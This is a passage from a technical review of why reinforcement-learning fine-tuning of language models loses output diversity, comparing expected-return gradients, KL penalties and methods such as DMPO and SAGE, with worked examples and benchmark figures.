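Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame neither the target nor the direction of the fit. In their view, maximising an average reward leads to collapse because the policy's own probabilities weight the average, so frequent outcomes receive larger updates. They analyse a simple policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each outcome. Following the exact gradient of expected reward changes the logit of outcome i at the rate

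π(i) · (r(i) − average reward)

In the soup example, both praise sentences earn 0.8 more than the initial average of 0.2. But "The soup was good." has a probability of 0.15 and "The soup was a joy." only 0.05, so the first logit rises three times as fast. The gap then widens as training continues:

| Share of praise | "Good" relative to "a joy" |
|---|---|
| 20% (base model) | 3 to 1 |
| 50% | 6 to 1 |
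| 90% | 23 to 1 |
| 99% | 112 to 1 |

This case has no random sampling and no penalty, and the two sentences have equal rewards. Every mixture of them is therefore optimal, but the gradient steadily moves towards the mixture with the least variety. This fits the number experiment, in which most runs settled on the number that was more common at the start. Random sampling can put the rarer number ahead early on, and the same process would then favour it.

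Sinha and colleagues go too far in saying that the collapse doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm or on regularisation. The natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the output distribution, removes the factor π(i) from the update, so the ratio between the two praise sentences stays at 3 to 1. A KL penalty changes the objective, so their equation no longer applies. With any positive β, the policy in this example would eventually settle at p*, where the ratio is again 3 to 1.

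A small penalty is too weak to do this quickly. When the ratio has reached 112 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the penalty gives "The soup was a joy." an advantage of only β · log(112/3). At β = 0.001, this is 0.004, while the difference in reward between praise and a complaint is 1. So a penalty that prevents collapse in theory may have little effect over a few hundred training steps.

Sinha and colleagues remedy this by dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which makes the policy produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. They estimate this probability from how often each outcome occurs in a group of samples. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good end points, GRPO collapsed onto one of them even with entropy regularisation. The scaled version found all of them and cut the distance to the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the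 improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

Estimating frequencies by counting works when outcomes repeat, as grid positions do. If every proof in a group of samples is worded differently, each has the same estimated frequency, and the scaling multiplies all the rewards by the same number. A developer would first have to decide which proofs to treat as the same.

This account could also explain the Lean results. At α = 0.999, α-DPG practically maximises expected reward, so its loss of coverage fits Sinha and colleagues' explanation as well as the argument about reverse KL. At low α, the pseudo-reward depends on p(x)/π(x), so it counteracts the advantage of frequent proofs much as dividing by their probability does.

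### Evidence from forgetting and distribution matching

Research on forgetting seems at first to favour the reverse KL. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, model a system that has learned an old task and is now learning a new one. In the simplest case, the outputs for the two tasks never overlap, the model can already perform both perfectly, and only the share w of old-task outputs remains to be learned. A forward-KL fit to data from the new task alone minimises

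−log(1 − w)

which is smallest at w = 0, so the model abandons the old task. A reverse-KL fit to a target in which the old task has share m minimises

w · log(w/m) + (1 − w) · log((1 − w)/(1 − m))

which is smallest at w = m, so the model retains it.

But these two objectives have different targets, and only the second target includes the old task. A reverse-KL fit to the new task alone would also end at w = 0. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a fraction of the data for the forward-KL fit comes from the old task, the model retains that fraction. When the model can represent the whole target, both directions of fit have the same optimum, so what the model keeps depends on what the target contains. Training can still fall short of that optimum. A reverse-KL fit learns from the model's own samples, and if small batches happen to contain no old-task outputs, the updates resemble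 training on the new task alone.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) agree with Kruszewski and colleagues that the reverse KL is to blame. But in their derivation, leaving out the entropy term puts all of the target's probability on the text with the highest reward. A forward-KL fit to that target would also produce only that text, so their argument is as much about the choice of target as about the choice of divergence.

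Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, adds a second loss to GRPO. It gives each answer sampled for a prompt a target share proportional to exp(r(x)/t), where t is a fixed temperature, and compares these shares with the policy's relative preferences among the same answers. Li and colleagues describe this as approximating a forward KL, but they use the squared difference for stability. As the policy's preference for an answer approaches 0, the gradient of the squared difference shrinks towards 0, while that of the forward KL does not. DMPO changes the target as well as the divergence, because it omits the base model's probabilities and so gives answers with equal rewards equal target shares.

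DMPO reached a solution-quality score of 43.9% on a benchmark of hard combinatorial problems such as route planning, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2.0%. These results show that the extra loss helps, but not which of its changes was responsible.

The rival explanations fit different cases. With a graded reward and a small β, the target is narrow, and fitting it better can't restore the variety. With a 0-or-1 reward and a KL penalty, the target is as varied as the base model's correct answers, so any further loss of variety must come from training or the network's limits. A developer can tell these cases apart by comparing the proportions of a model's answers before and after training. If the proportions of two correct answers have changed much more than their rewards and β imply, the target isn't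 the cause. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is compatible with both explanations, since its abstract says that the regulariser determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers now leave out the KL penalty when the reward comes from a verifier. Kruszewski and colleagues use β = 0 by default and cite three earlier examples, including DAPO (an open-source training system) and Magistral (a reasoning model from Mistral AI). Four of their seven baselines have no penalty, and two have a β of 0.001. Leaving out the penalty makes sense because a verifier, unlike a learned reward, stays reliable when the trained model moves far from the base model. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, accuracy on questions with checkable answers also rose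 as β fell.

Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the base model. Every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it can produce one proof or a thousand. The training procedure keeps the policy close instead. Learning rates are low, runs are often short, and a policy that learns from its own samples tends to reach a nearby solution, as in the experiments that Lambert reviews.

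PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, so the training objective doesn't reward moving a token's probability up or down by more than a set proportion in one step. This makes training steadier, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the base model in total, because clipping compares the policy only with its own recent version. With a limit of 20%, a probability could in principle grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step, which over 200 steps would multiply it by about 10¹⁶.

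In the Lean experiment, Kruszewski and colleagues measured how likely each model's proofs of one test problem were under the base model. All the proofs were highly probable, including GRPO's, but GRPO wrote 16 identical proofs for this problem. Training without a KL penalty had kept the proofs likely but lost the variety that the entropy part of the penalty would have encouraged.

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that developers should neither drop the reverse-KL penalty nor replace it with a forward one. In their account, dropping it lets the policy overfit to sparse rewards and exploit flaws in them, while a forward penalty spreads probability over texts that earn no reward. They keep the reverse penalty but multiply the base model inside it by a guide function q(x), which changes the optimum to

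q(x) · π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Setting q to 3 for "The soup was a joy." and to 1 for the other sentences would make the two praise sentences equally common. For real problems, nobody knows in advance which correct solutions the model rarely produces, so Lee and colleagues use signals such as the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high where several continuations are plausible. On three sets of mathematics problems, this raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Math with each of three training algorithms. The guide favours unusual texts whether or not they are correct, so the verifier is still needed to reject the incorrect ones.
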